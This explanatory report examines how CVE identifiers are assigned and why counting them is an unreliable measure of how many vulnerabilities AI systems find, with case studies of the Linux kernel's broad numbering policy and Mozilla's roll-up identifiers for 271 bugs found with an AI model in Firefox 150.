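# CVE identifiers as a unit for counting AI-discovered vulnerabilities

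## What a CVE identifier is and how a flaw gets one

A CVE identifier is a public serial number for a security flaw in software or hardware. It has the form CVE-2026-109618, where CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, 2026 is a year and 109618 is a sequence number. Each published identifier has a CVE record that names at least one affected product, describes the flaw and links to at least one public page about it. The CVE list has grown from 321 entries in 1999 to more than 300,000 now (Rijo 2026, *CVE*).

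The CVE Program keeps a list of identifiers so that people can refer to a vulnerability by a shared name. Without one, a software maker, a company that sells scanning tools and a hospital's IT staff could not be sure they were discussing the same flaw in a piece of software. According to the CVE Program's glossary, each identifier therefore refers to one specific vulnerability. According to its overview, reprinted in OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, there is one record for each vulnerability in the catalogue. Most of the trouble with counting identifiers arises because practice does not always follow this one-to-one rule.

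The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the CVE programme. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it, and a Board with members from organisations including CISA, Microsoft, GitHub and Red Hat approves its rules. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law after contract trouble in 2025. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by August officials were warning against rules so rigid that the programme could not adapt.

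Hundreds of organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), issue identifiers and publish records, each within an agreed scope. For many CNAs, that scope is their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams, bug bounty companies or vulnerability databases. If no CNA's scope covers a product, the request goes to a CNA of last resort. MITRE runs one and takes requests from the public. It asks requesters to name the affected product, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that the flaw is unique and valid.

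The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, is separate from the CVE list and draws its records from it. NVD's *CVE FAQs* explain that its staff issue no identifiers and take no part in disclosure. They copy each record, usually within an hour of publication, and may then enrich it with a severity rating from 0 to 10 (the CVSS score), a weakness type and a machine-readable list of affected products. After a long backlog, the NVD cut back and now aims to enrich only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that meets a federal definition of "critical". Other records keep their identifiers but lack these additions.

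### What counts as one vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) sets out the requirements for issuers. Version 4.2.0 has been in force since 25 August 2026. It uses "must" for mandatory provisions, "should" for recommended ones and "may" for discretionary ones. Most of the provisions on counting are only recommendations.

Under these rules, a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means that secrets leak, data changes without permission, or the system stops working. A second clause adds any conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, the issuer has a good deal of discretion. Behaviour without a security impact should not count, nor should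 plain flooding attacks. Software made insecure on purpose for teaching gets no identifiers.

CNAs also add their own criteria. For example, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *cve criteria* limit identifiers to flaws in released products and quote a narrower definition of vulnerability than the 2026 rules do.

Two bugs should get separate CVE identifiers if they are what the rules call "Independently Fixable", which means, roughly, that a developer could fix one without fixing the other. Two conditions that only do harm together, such as an arithmetic overflow that causes a memory overflow, get one identifier. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one identifier. If the first fix was incomplete, the rules let the issuer either assign a new identifier to the remaining flaw or keep the old one.

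Issuers are often unsure, and the rules set a default for several kinds of doubt. Some of these defaults raise the count and some lower it.

| The CNA cannot tell whether... | Default | Effect on the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the issue is a vulnerability at all | assign an identifier | up |
| two issues are independently fixable | assign one identifier | down |
| two products share the vulnerable code | assign separate identifiers | up |
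| there is a secure way to use a flawed specification | assign one to each vulnerable implementation | up |

*VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026), a blog post by a veteran of the commercial database VulnDB, gives two examples of how far practice can stray. One CVE identifier from 2006 corresponds to as many as 66 separate entries in another database. In 2018, three identifiers went to the same vulnerable function in one file of one product. Jericho picked these as illustrations, so they show the range rather than the typical case. In the 2006 example, neither database was necessarily wrong, since the two had different policies on where one vulnerability ends and the next begins. Jericho argues that a database has to settle on such a policy and stick to it before anyone can trust its statistics. That consistency is hard to achieve when CVE identifiers come from hundreds of issuers.

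According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September, members discussed records that bundle several distinct vulnerabilities under one identifier, known as a roll-up identifier. Three roll-up identifiers, for example, covered 271 AI-found bugs in Firefox 150. The Board planned a narrow change from "should" to "must" wherever the rules call for one vulnerability per identifier, a review of known bundled records, and escalating consequences for CNAs that do not comply. The minutes describe this plan but do not give the outcome of a vote. Any change would apply only to new identifiers, because the rules forbid retroactive application.

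### From a finding to a published record

Suppose an AI system reads the source code of an open-source image-decoding library and flags a line where a malformed file could make the program write past the end of its memory. This finding is only a suspicion until the finder confirms it. That check should remove false alarms, but a real flaw also gets no identifier if no one has time to look at it. A flaw in unreleased code also gets none, at least from an issuer like the Erlang foundation. At a July 2026 forum, Ken Williams of Broadcom mentioned that AI tools were finding vulnerabilities in pre-production code (CVE Program, 2026). Catching a flaw before release may be the most useful work an AI system does, but it typically produces no identifier.

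Next the finder has to report the flaw to someone who can act on it. Daniel Larson of CISA told the same forum that AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects and in components buried inside other software, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifiers. Even when a project has an active maintainer, the report can be overlooked among many others. Stig Palmquist, of the archive that distributes Perl software, described a rising volume of duplicates and false positives, along with AI-written reports so long that the legitimate ones are harder to assess. A duplicate report of a real flaw doesn't get a new identifier, because each flaw gets only one, however many people or systems found it.

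Then the maintainers have to decide whether the bug is a security problem. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes how this works at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The curl team is the CNA for its own code. It first judges whether a report describes a vulnerability, then grades the real ones from LOW to CRITICAL. In rare cases the team can imagine a minuscule risk, but only under extreme and convoluted conditions. It treats these as lower than LOW and gives them no CVE identifier. Under the CVE rules, if a supplier (the maker or maintainer of a product) concludes that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree. The rules have no matching provision for when a supplier concludes that there is no vulnerability.

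The repair usually comes next. An identifier belongs to the vulnerability, so issuers should assign one whether or not a fix exists. But this is the stage where a real flaw can most easily go uncounted, because a maintainer may fix the code and write an ordinary note in the change log without getting an identifier. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should disclose and number a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires other people to act or to assess their risk. Disclosing other flaws is optional. For example, when a supplier has already patched an online service, its customers may not need to do anything, so the supplier can often leave the flaw undisclosed. The Linux kernel's developers, by contrast, number almost any fix that might matter to security.

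Assignment itself can take seconds. Stenberg describes it as a single automated request. The CNA reserves a number, possibly long before the fix is out, and the gate at this point is refusal. The CNA with the most fitting scope, often the supplier, has the right of first refusal, and what follows a refusal depends on the state of the flaw:

- If the flaw is already public, and the CNA declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root has to direct another issuer to number it, within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
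- If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the person who asked has to open a dispute.
- If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA accepts that it is a vulnerability but will not number it, the requester may go to a CNA of last resort, or may number it directly if the requester is itself a CNA with the right scope. The August 2026 revision made clear that this case needs no dispute.

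The same revision added that a CNA loses its right of first refusal if the only way to request an identifier from it comes with terms that hinder assigning one or publishing the record.

Under the rules, a supplier's refusal is never final, but appealing one takes persistence. MITRE notes that such disputes are common with CNAs that have a "bug bar", meaning that they assign identifiers only to flaws above some level of risk. A request that reaches MITRE this way gets no priority over others. Appeals do sometimes work. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from early 2026 describe a case in which a supplier's CNA and a second CNA, acting for a researcher, could not agree on whether a reported flaw was a vulnerability, and the second CNA eventually published the record.

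The last step is publishing the record, which a CNA may do only if a public page about the flaw exists by then. A CNA must not hold identifiers for flaws it intends to keep secret. An advisory sometimes mentions an identifier before the CNA has filed the record. The programme calls these identifiers "Reserved but Public", and they don't appear in the NVD, which leaves out reserved identifiers.

### Reserved, published, rejected, disputed

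Every CVE record is in one of three states. *Reserved* means that someone has set the number aside but has not published the details. *Published* means that the CNA has filled in the record and released it. *Rejected* means that nobody should use the number any more, because it duplicated another, the requester withdrew it, or the CNA assigned it in error. A rejected record stays on the list so that people who come across the number know it is invalid. It also stays in NVD, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, so a query that does not exclude rejected records will count it.

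*Disputed* is a tag on a record, not a fourth state, so a disputed record still counts as published. Guests on the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags* podcast explained that the tag means someone, often the supplier, contests the vulnerability or the content of the record, and that it can be temporary or indefinite.

Few CVE identifiers are rejected or disputed. The security company runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* audited the 2023 identifiers and found 603 rejected out of 31,103, or just under 2%. Of those, 517 had never been published and 86 were rejected after publication. Another 126 carried the disputed tag at the time of the audit. These low numbers could mean that nearly all published records describe real flaws or, a possibility runZero raises, that disputing a record may be so much trouble that few people do it. The figures can't show which explanation is right, and they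 predate the surge of AI-generated reports.

### Why people count identifiers to measure AI

It is reasonable to use CVE identifiers as evidence of what an AI system can do. If a company announces that its model has found thousands of flaws, outsiders have to take its word for it. An identifier has a public record, so anyone can open it and follow the link. It is also dated, so readers can compare how many identifiers an AI system received before and after a new model came out. Most importantly, someone other than the finder usually issues it. A supplier that assigns an identifier to a flaw in its own product has read the report and publicly accepted that the flaw existed, which it has little reason to do for an imaginary one.

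Each property has limits. The year in an identifier may be the year of disclosure, publication or reservation, so a CVE-2026 number does not prove that the flaw was discovered in 2026. Finder and issuer are not separate when a supplier uses an AI system to find flaws in its own code and then assigns the identifiers itself. They may also be the same when the finder is an outsider. According to ThreatCluster's *AISLE Expands CVE Numbering Authority Scope Under ENISA*, the company AISLE, which uses AI to find flaws, gained permission in August 2026 to assign identifiers to those it finds in other people's software when no other CNA covers the product. A CNA of last resort may do little to assess a flaw. MITRE looks for reasonable evidence only "to the extent practical".

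People inside the programme are warier of the numbers than those who quote them. Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security argued at the July forum that CVE is a naming system and that total volume is a poor measure of risk. His colleague Ben Edwards examined each CNA's publication data for signs of an AI effect. He saw some recent growth but stressed that a finding becomes a record only after human review and coordination. In guidance of 25 August 2026, CISA told federal agencies that the programme is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

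### A formula for the count

The following formula separates the ways a CVE count can differ from the number of underlying flaws. It was made for this report and does not come from the CVE Program or the research literature.

C = Σ_i (F_i × p_i × k_i) + E

C is the number of identifiers credited to an AI system on the counting date. The sum runs over issuers i. F_i is the number of real flaws the system found within issuer i's scope, p_i is the share of those flaws that had an identifier by the counting date, and k_i is the average number of identifiers per numbered flaw. E is the number of identifiers assigned to things that are not flaws.

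A false alarm that the finder discards does not affect any term. After that stage, p_i is lower if nobody reads the report, a maintainer grades the bug as too minor, the bug is fixed quietly, or its number is still in reserve. Because p_i refers to a date, the same set of flaws can give a larger C three months later with no new discoveries. If an issuer follows the counting rule exactly, k_i equals 1. Roll-up identifiers lower it below 1, and duplicate identifiers raise it above 1. The advice to assign a number when in doubt adds to E.

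In a hypothetical case, one AI system finds 200 real flaws in a project whose CNA assigns a separate CVE identifier to 90% of them, so C is 180. Another system finds 200 real flaws in a product whose supplier assigns identifiers to half of them and groups 20 bugs under each identifier, so C is 200 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 5. The systems found the same number of real flaws, but their counts differ by a factor of 36.

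For a single issuer, the number of flaws found is F = (C − E) / (p × k). Usually only C is public. Sometimes an issuer lists the bugs behind each identifier, which gives k. Calculating p requires a record of the flaws that got no number, and few organisations publish one. Without those values, the ratio of two systems' counts equals the ratio of the flaws they found only if p × k is the same for both systems' issuers and E is small enough to ignore.

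## The Linux kernel: identifiers for almost any fix that might matter to security

Linux runs most of the world's servers and, as part of Android, most of its phones. The kernel is the part of Linux that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. In the first half of 2026 it had 2,308 new CVE identifiers, more than the products of any other supplier, compared with 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026). On 19 and 20 July the kernel's developers published another 432 in about 31 hours. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, pointed this out in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), a message to a security mailing list.

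Much of these totals comes from the kernel team's unusually low threshold for assigning identifiers. The team assigns one to nearly every bug fix that might matter to security, whether or not anyone has shown that an attacker could use the bug. In the formula for the count, this makes p (the share of real flaws that get an identifier) high, and probably E (the identifiers for things that are not flaws) as well. An AI system that searches the kernel will therefore tend to collect more identifiers than an equally good one that searches other software.

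### Why the kernel developers took over the numbering

For decades the kernel developers avoided CVE identifiers. According to Thorsten Leemhuis in *Linux: Criticism, reasons and consequences of the CVE flood in the kernel*, they sometimes deleted them from patch descriptions to hide that a change fixed a security problem. Other organisations assigned identifiers to kernel flaws anyway, four to six a week. On the *CVEs* page of the Linux kernel documentation, the developers complain that outsiders often did this "in inappropriate ways and for inappropriate reasons".

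MITRE announced on 13 February 2024 that the kernel project had become a CNA, according to jericho.blog's *The Linux CNA* (2024). Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases and is the main person behind its CVE numbering, saw this as part of a trend. He wrote that open-source projects were becoming CNAs so that nobody else could assign CVE identifiers to flaws in their code without involving them, as Slashdot reported in *Linux Becomes a CVE Numbering Authority (Like Curl and Python)*.

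The kernel developers claim more control over kernel CVE identifiers than the CVE rules give them. In their documentation, they tell readers not to treat an identifier for a supported kernel version as valid if anyone else issued it. The rules give a supplier only the right of first refusal.

In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (2024), Lee Jones, a member of the numbering team, gave another argument for the change. Many distributors, the companies that package Linux for customers, used to copy only the numbered fixes into their older kernels and assume those kernels were then secure. Jones, who admits to doing some of this, says it left out hundreds of security-related fixes. If the team numbers every fix that might matter, a distributor that works from the list misses far fewer.

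### From a bug fix to an identifier

Kroah-Hartman described the current procedure in *Linux CVE assignment process*, posted on 16 February 2026. Developers change the kernel about nine times an hour. They mark bug fixes so that maintainers can copy them into the stable releases, which receive repairs but no new features. About 30 marked fixes arrive each day, and the team that assigns CVE identifiers reads only those. If an unmarked change turns out to fix a real problem, Kroah-Hartman expects that someone will eventually ask the maintainers to copy it too.

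The team's three core members each review the fixes differently. Kroah-Hartman goes through every patch in an email program. A second member uses a tool that queries large language models and then checks their answers. The third searches for telltale text patterns and reviews the results by hand. All three file their lists in a public repository, and a program marks a fix for an identifier if at least two of the three members chose it. A few developers outside the core team also send in lists. When one of them and only one core member chose a fix, the team looks at it again.

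The voting rule used to be stricter. Jones wrote in June 2024 that a fix needed all three votes, and that the team re-reviewed and discussed fixes with two. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer independently picks out 80% of the fixes that deserve a number and wrongly picks 10% of those that don't. Requiring three votes would assign numbers to 0.8³, or 51%, of the deserving fixes and 0.1% of the others. Requiring two would assign them to 3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³, or 90%, and 2.8%, respectively. The real difference must be smaller, because the team took a second look at two-vote fixes and because reviewers who read the same patch description tend to make the same mistakes. Still, loosening the voting rule can raise both p and E while the bugs stay the same.

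The team usually assigns the number one to two weeks after the fix appears in a release, so that users have time to update first. The finder doesn't have to request it, argue for it or even know about it. Someone who wants a number sooner can email the team, and developers with a conference talk or a paper deadline often do. According to the documentation, the team also reserves a batch of identifiers for unfixed flaws, but hands these out only on request.

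Kroah-Hartman writes that the kernel's CVE team often gets a review wrong and withdraws the identifier when a maintainer explains why the bug was harmless. Under the documentation's rules, only the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel may dispute an identifier.

### What gets a number and what does not

The kernel sits beneath every other program on a machine, so Kroah-Hartman argues that "almost any type of bug that can affect a running system" can be a vulnerability. The team applies the CVE Program's definition of the term. His post gives these rules of thumb:

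| The fix repairs... | Identifier? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a crash or lock-up that a user can trigger | yes | it makes the system unavailable |
| a memory leak, an overflow, or use of memory after its release | yes | typical ways into a system |
| a leak of kernel secrets to ordinary programs | yes, with an exception for some memory addresses | any local user can work those addresses out |
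| an internal warning that a user can set off | yes | some systems halt on any warning |
| data loss, data corruption or filesystem corruption | no | the team reads the CVE definition as excluding them |
| some crashes from a damaged or malicious disk image | only if the checking program had found nothing wrong with the image | users should check an untrusted image before opening it |
| a defect in a processor | usually no | the hardware maker should number it |
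| poor performance, or a bug that no user can trigger | no | it is not a vulnerability |

Kernel code contains checks, written as WARN, that normally log a message and let the system continue. An optional setting, panic_on_warn, makes the machine stop at the first warning. Kroah-Hartman says a few billion embedded devices and many cloud servers use it. On those machines, a user who can trigger a warning can crash the system, so the kernel team assigns the fix a CVE identifier. Kroah-Hartman writes that the total number of identifiers would drop greatly without this setting.

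In the August 2026 slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman advised people who want to protect their systems to turn panic_on_warn off. If enough of them did, there would be less reason to number these fixes. A large part of the kernel's count therefore depends on how users configure their machines.

The exclusion of data loss is harder to understand. Kroah-Hartman says he would personally assign CVEs to such bugs, but that the CVE Program's definition doesn't allow it. When a reader asked why corrupted data doesn't count as harm to integrity or availability, he replied that this was the CVE Program's position and that he doesn't write the rules (gregkh, 2026). The definition doesn't mention data loss. The reason may be that these bugs mostly occur by accident, with no attacker to exploit them, but he doesn't say so. Jones, on the same team, included data corruption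 in his 2024 list of things he looks for. An AI system that specialised in finding filesystem corruption bugs could prevent many users from losing files and still have a CVE count close to zero.

### The numbers since 2024

| Period | Kernel identifiers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before February 2024 | 4 to 6 a week, from other issuers | Leemhuis |
| first 13 days as a CNA | 76 | jericho.blog |
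| February to autumn 2024 | about 3,375, with about 100 withdrawn | Leemhuis |
| February 2026 | about 60 a week | *Linux CVE assignment process* |
| January to June 2026 | 2,308, or about 89 a week | Linuxiac |
| 19 and 20 July 2026 | 432 in 31 hours | Schaumann |

The jump in 2024 isn't evidence about code quality, because a different group had begun assigning identifiers under a different rule. Part of the 2024 total also came from fixes made in earlier years, which the team had to number when it became a CNA. Leemhuis reports a pace of about 55 identifiers a week in autumn 2024, which would give roughly 1,700 since February, half the actual figure. The older fixes presumably account for most of the other half. Masami Ichikawa (2024), in *New CVE entries this week*, counted 685 new kernel identifiers in a single weekly report that May. The report gives no cause, but the older fixes would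 explain it.

The hundred or so withdrawals are about 3% of the identifiers issued by then. In runZero's audit, the rate of rejection after publication was only about 0.3%. The kernel team may make more mistakes, or it may be more willing to admit them, since it publishes its reviews and invites objections.

The share of kernel changes that receive a CVE identifier depends on which changes are counted. Jones defended the kernel team by pointing out that it had assigned identifiers to only 863 of 16,514 changes between two releases, or 5%, but that total seems to include new features and cleanup as well as fixes. According to Kroah-Hartman's 2026 figures, the team reviews about 210 marked bug fixes a week and assigns identifiers to about 60, or close to 30%. By either measure, most changes get no identifier, so the claim that the team numbers "every bug" is wrong.

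### The 432 identifiers of July 2026

SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reported speculation that AI-assisted bug hunting caused the burst, a natural guess given how quickly such tools were improving that year.

Kroah-Hartman gave a more mundane explanation the next day in his reply to Schaumann, *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026). He had fallen far behind on the review queue during six weeks of conferences and holidays, and had spent part of a weekend catching up. The fixes had been waiting in the team's public repository for weeks.

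His explanation roughly fits the publication rate. At the average pace of the first half of 2026, 432 identifiers are about five weeks' worth, so a team six weeks behind would have produced a burst of about this size without any sudden change in the code or in the tools that search it. However, the team had published more than 40 other identifiers earlier in July, and according to Kroah-Hartman the queue still wasn't quite empty, so fixes were probably arriving somewhat faster than before.

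The explanation covers the timing of the burst but not how the bugs were found. In the same message, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the number of issues found by language models was still rising and that it would take at least 18 months to catch up. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 432 fixes began with an AI system.

Sorting the identifiers by the kernel release that contains the fix is a better way to look for an AI effect, because a reviewer's holiday doesn't change which release contains a fix. Kroah-Hartman posted such a chart in late August 2026. According to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026), the 6.x releases averaged around 500 identifiers each, version 7.0 passed 1,000 and version 7.2 reached 1,500. New releases come out every nine or ten weeks, so 500 per release matches the 50 to 60 a week that the team reported until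 early 2026, and 1,500 per release is about 160 a week.

This rise is probably real. The looser voting rule can't easily explain it, since two votes were already enough in February 2026, when the team was still numbering about 60 fixes a week. Delays in numbering would make the latest release look smaller, because some of its fixes are still waiting. Kroah-Hartman hinted at the cause when he joked, from his gregkh account, that "some random tools got a bit better in finding bugs". Reports to the kernel's private security list are separate evidence. According to *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, they rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day over about two years. An earlier increase had been "AI slop", but most of the new reports were correct.

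Even so, the chart shows only how many flaws developers fixed and numbered. Asked whether it counted flaws created or fixed, Kroah-Hartman answered "Fixed", according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report on the chart. In September he told curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, that the kernel team was "fixing lots of old debt". He added that the team had only really tracked identifiers since 2024, so earlier years are hard to compare.

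### The case against the policy, and the replies

Jericho, the VulnDB veteran, objected within two weeks of the change. Jericho defines a vulnerability as a bug that lets someone cross a privilege boundary, for example from an ordinary user to an administrator. A bug that only an administrator can trigger usually doesn't meet this definition. Jericho accepts that a harmless-looking bug may turn out to be exploitable but wants some evidence of that before anyone assigns a CVE identifier.

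Two early records show the problem. In one, the code-scanning tool Coverity had flagged a possible read past the end of a block of memory. The developer fixed it but noted that "there is no actual issue right now", because a later check prevents the read. In the other, a developer added a check for failed memory allocation to satisfy the scanners, while explaining that such small allocations can't fail in current kernels. Both fixes got identifiers. Jericho wanted MITRE to revoke the project's CNA status or put it under the supervision of a more experienced CNA.

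Jericho also cited *SyzBridge*, a study of kernel bugs, as evidence that such bugs rarely lead to a working attack. *SyzBridge* counted only five exploitable vulnerabilities since 2017 among the bugs that syzbot, an automated crash-finding service, had reported from the main kernel. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because writing an exploit takes skilled work and nobody attempts it for most bugs. The same passage mentions a tool that classed 183 of 1,170 such bugs (about 16%) as high-risk.

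After the July burst, Peter Gutmann (2026) of the University of Auckland suggested in Schaumann's thread that the policy was "malicious compliance", meaning that the team follows the CVE rules so literally that the result is useless. He wrote that, without analysing each one, nobody could tell whether the 432 might be a single security problem and a lot of corrected typos. This suspicion dates back to a 2019 talk in which Kroah-Hartman floated the idea of destroying the CVE system by requesting a number for every patch. Jones says this was never the plan.

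Distributors complained about the workload. Their customers expect an answer about every identifier, and some of the distributors' systems run in places such as hospitals, where certification rules make updates slow and expensive. Leemhuis adds that many kernel developers thought a large share of the identifiers were unjustified.

The kernel team replies that it can't do better, since it doesn't know how people use its code. Jones writes that a bug nobody can reach on one machine may be easy to exploit on another, and that a minor bug can be one step in a longer attack. Kroah-Hartman tells users to install every stable release and stop choosing among fixes. Those who must choose can compare the files listed in each CVE record with those in their own kernel, which he says leaves about 10% of the identifiers to look at.

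David A. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but was speaking for himself, replied to Gutmann. He wrote that the team doesn't assign CVE identifiers to typos, but when it can't be sure that a bug is harmless, it presumes the bug is a vulnerability. He also wrote that AI is getting very good at turning minor bugs into vulnerabilities. If so, some identifiers that looked unjustified in 2024 will turn out to refer to real flaws, and they would move from E to F in the formula. Wheeler gave no figures, so it's hard to say how many.

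Not every distributor agreed with the critics. Marcus Meissner (2026) of the distributor SUSE pointed out in the thread that the kernel project had issued thousands of identifiers since 2024, and that SUSE had coped by adjusting its tools and automating heavily.

Sultan Alsawaf (2026), another contributor to the thread, who works on the kernel at the distributor CIQ, had a chain of Anthropic's Claude models sort all 481 identifiers published between 1 and 23 July to find out what they contained. The cheapest models set aside 214 from the descriptions alone. The next stage read the code of the remaining fixes and dropped 204. A stronger model analysed the last 63 in depth, dropped 36, and then tried to refute its own conclusions about the other 27. The run cost about $192.

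Alsawaf's report found that none of the 481 called for an emergency patch on ordinary systems. Nine were serious, but only for people with a particular setup, such as a cloud host that runs untrusted guests on certain AMD processors. The report gives the other 472 one line each, and a few of those lines support Jericho. One bug was "not exploitable", another was a false warning, and in a third case the missing code made no difference. But the report dismisses most of the bugs for other reasons, for instance because the flaw needs unusual hardware, can only crash the machine, or already has a fix. Those bugs may well be vulnerabilities that few people need to worry about. The triage therefore shows that E is above zero in the kernel but not how large it is. It also relied on language models, which first rated two harmless bugs as routes to administrator rights and corrected the ratings only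 at a later stage.

A cleaner count is hard to get by filtering on severity. Kroah-Hartman insists that any severity score is false unless the scorer knows exactly how a given system uses Linux. Yet NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 06/15/2026* (2026) lists 40 kernel records with severity values under the kernel CNA's name. NIST's analysts agreed with 274 of the 320 individual ratings. On several records, they disagreed with the CNA about whether an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network or needed access to the machine first.

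Kroah-Hartman and Wheeler's policy is reasonable for people who run Linux, because they lose little if the list is too long and may lose a lot if it is too short. Someone who wants to measure discoveries has the opposite interest, and Jericho's objection holds for that purpose. A kernel identifier shows that at least two reviewers thought a fix might matter to security, and usually that nobody persuaded them otherwise, but not that anyone demonstrated an attack.

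### Counting an AI system's kernel bugs

This count is of fixes, each a single commit (a recorded change to the code). This usually gives one identifier per bug, but it can overcount or undercount bugs. According to the documentation, many bugs take several successive fixes to resolve, and ideally each fix would get its own number. One flaw that needed three commits could then add three to an AI system's count, while a single commit that repaired two related bugs would add one.

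Counting fixes handles duplicate reports well. Researchers now run the same AI tools on the kernel and report the same bugs at the same time. This was part of the reason Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026, according to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* (2026). Ten reports of one bug lead to one fix and one identifier. But if each of the ten finders lists that identifier among its discoveries, their totals add up to more than the kernel's.

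False findings are a greater risk here than in projects where someone must first argue that a bug is a vulnerability. In his August slides, Kroah-Hartman put the error rate of the best models at a quarter. Maintainers should catch most of those errors when they look at the code, but some may still lead to patches because maintainers will often accept a harmless extra check. If the patch description mentions an out-of-bounds read, two reviewers may then vote to assign it a CVE identifier. The Coverity complaint received an identifier this way in 2024. How often this happens with AI findings is unknown.

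The dates on which CVEs are assigned can also mislead. Suppose an AI system finds 20 qualifying bugs a week from the start of June, and maintainers fix them all promptly. If the reviewers are away for six weeks, the system's count stays at zero until mid-July and then jumps to 120. If its developer released a new model in the second week of July, the jump would look like proof of the new model's ability. An analyst can avoid this mistake by using the date of the fix, because each kernel record identifies the commit that fixed the bug. The fix date still isn't the date of discovery, but it doesn't depend on when the reviewers were away.

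Comparisons with other suppliers are riskier still. Kroah-Hartman says that Apple, Microsoft and others submit only the flaws they rate as high severity, while open-source projects have to report everything because they can't know how people use their code. He has an interest in this account of his competitors. If he is right, an AI system that found the same mixture of minor and serious bugs in Linux and in Windows would get far more identifiers for the Linux bugs.

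The team doesn't consider who found a bug when it decides whether to assign an identifier, so the record may not name the finder. The text of a kernel record comes from the developer's description of the fix. In four records for Intel's i915 graphics driver, starting with CVE-2026-68241, that description includes a note that AI-assisted static analysis found the bugs and Intel's product security team confirmed them. Without that note, the four bugs would still have received identifiers, but nobody could have told from the records that AI was involved.

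## Firefox 150: 271 AI-found bugs inside three identifiers

Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and assigns its CVE identifiers. When it released Firefox 150 on 21 April 2026, it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that the new version fixed 271 vulnerabilities Mozilla had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Mozilla's advisory of the same day, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150* (2026), listed 41 identifiers, and only three of them credited Claude.

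Both documents were accurate. The kernel team gives almost every relevant fix its own CVE identifier, but Mozilla groups nearly all the bugs its own staff find into a few roll-up identifiers. Mozilla's staff ran the model themselves, so the 271 bugs went into roll-ups too.

### The three roll-up identifiers

Mozilla explained its counting in early May, in a set of questions and answers at the end of *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Firefox 150 had three roll-up identifiers for internally found bugs:

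| Identifier | Bugs, as Mozilla gave them | Editions affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 | Firefox 149 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 | Firefox 149, ESR 140, ESR 115 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 | Firefox 149, ESR 140 |
| Total | 316 | |

ESR stands for Extended Support Release, a slower-changing edition for organisations. The total is 316 rather than 271 because Mozilla's security team found another 45 bugs by hand, with other AI models and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks.

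Mozilla seems to have swapped the first two figures in its explanation. The record for CVE-2026-6785 that NVD received from Mozilla lists 154 bug numbers, which would leave 55 for CVE-2026-6784. The list in Tenable's *CVE-2026-6786* (2026) has 107, as Mozilla said. The swap doesn't change the total, but it affects estimates of how old the bugs were. If the records are right, almost half of the bugs were also present in ESR 115, the oldest edition affected.

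Each roll-up covers one combination of affected editions. Mozilla's February advisory, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 148* (2026), has three roll-ups for the same three combinations. If Mozilla keeps to this pattern, its staff could find 30 or 3,000 bugs in a release and still issue three identifiers.

A roll-up record also contains little information about the underlying bugs. The description in NVD's *CVE-2026-6784 Detail* (2026) names the affected versions and adds that some of the bugs "showed evidence of memory corruption". The other two records have the same wording. Each links to a list of bug reports, but Mozilla usually keeps these reports private for several months after a fix, which is presumably why NVD marks the link for CVE-2026-6785 as broken.

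In May, Mozilla made a sample of 12 bug reports public early. Four of them are listed under CVE-2026-6785 and CVE-2026-6786. One describes a 20-year-old flaw in the code that handles XSLT, a language for transforming web documents, in which the browser could keep using memory after releasing it. The CVE list covers this flaw and 153 others with a single generic sentence.

The lists don't show how Mozilla found each bug, so an outsider can check the total of 316 but has to rely on Mozilla for the count of 271 found with AI.

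### April's 423 fixes

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases. In 2025 it had fixed between 20 and 30 in a typical month, and in February and March 2026 between 60 and 70. It broke the April total down as follows, with the three middle rows estimated from its statement that 111 bugs split roughly into thirds:

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
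| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| the same pipeline with other AI models | about 37 |
| other internal techniques, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| reports from outside | 41 |

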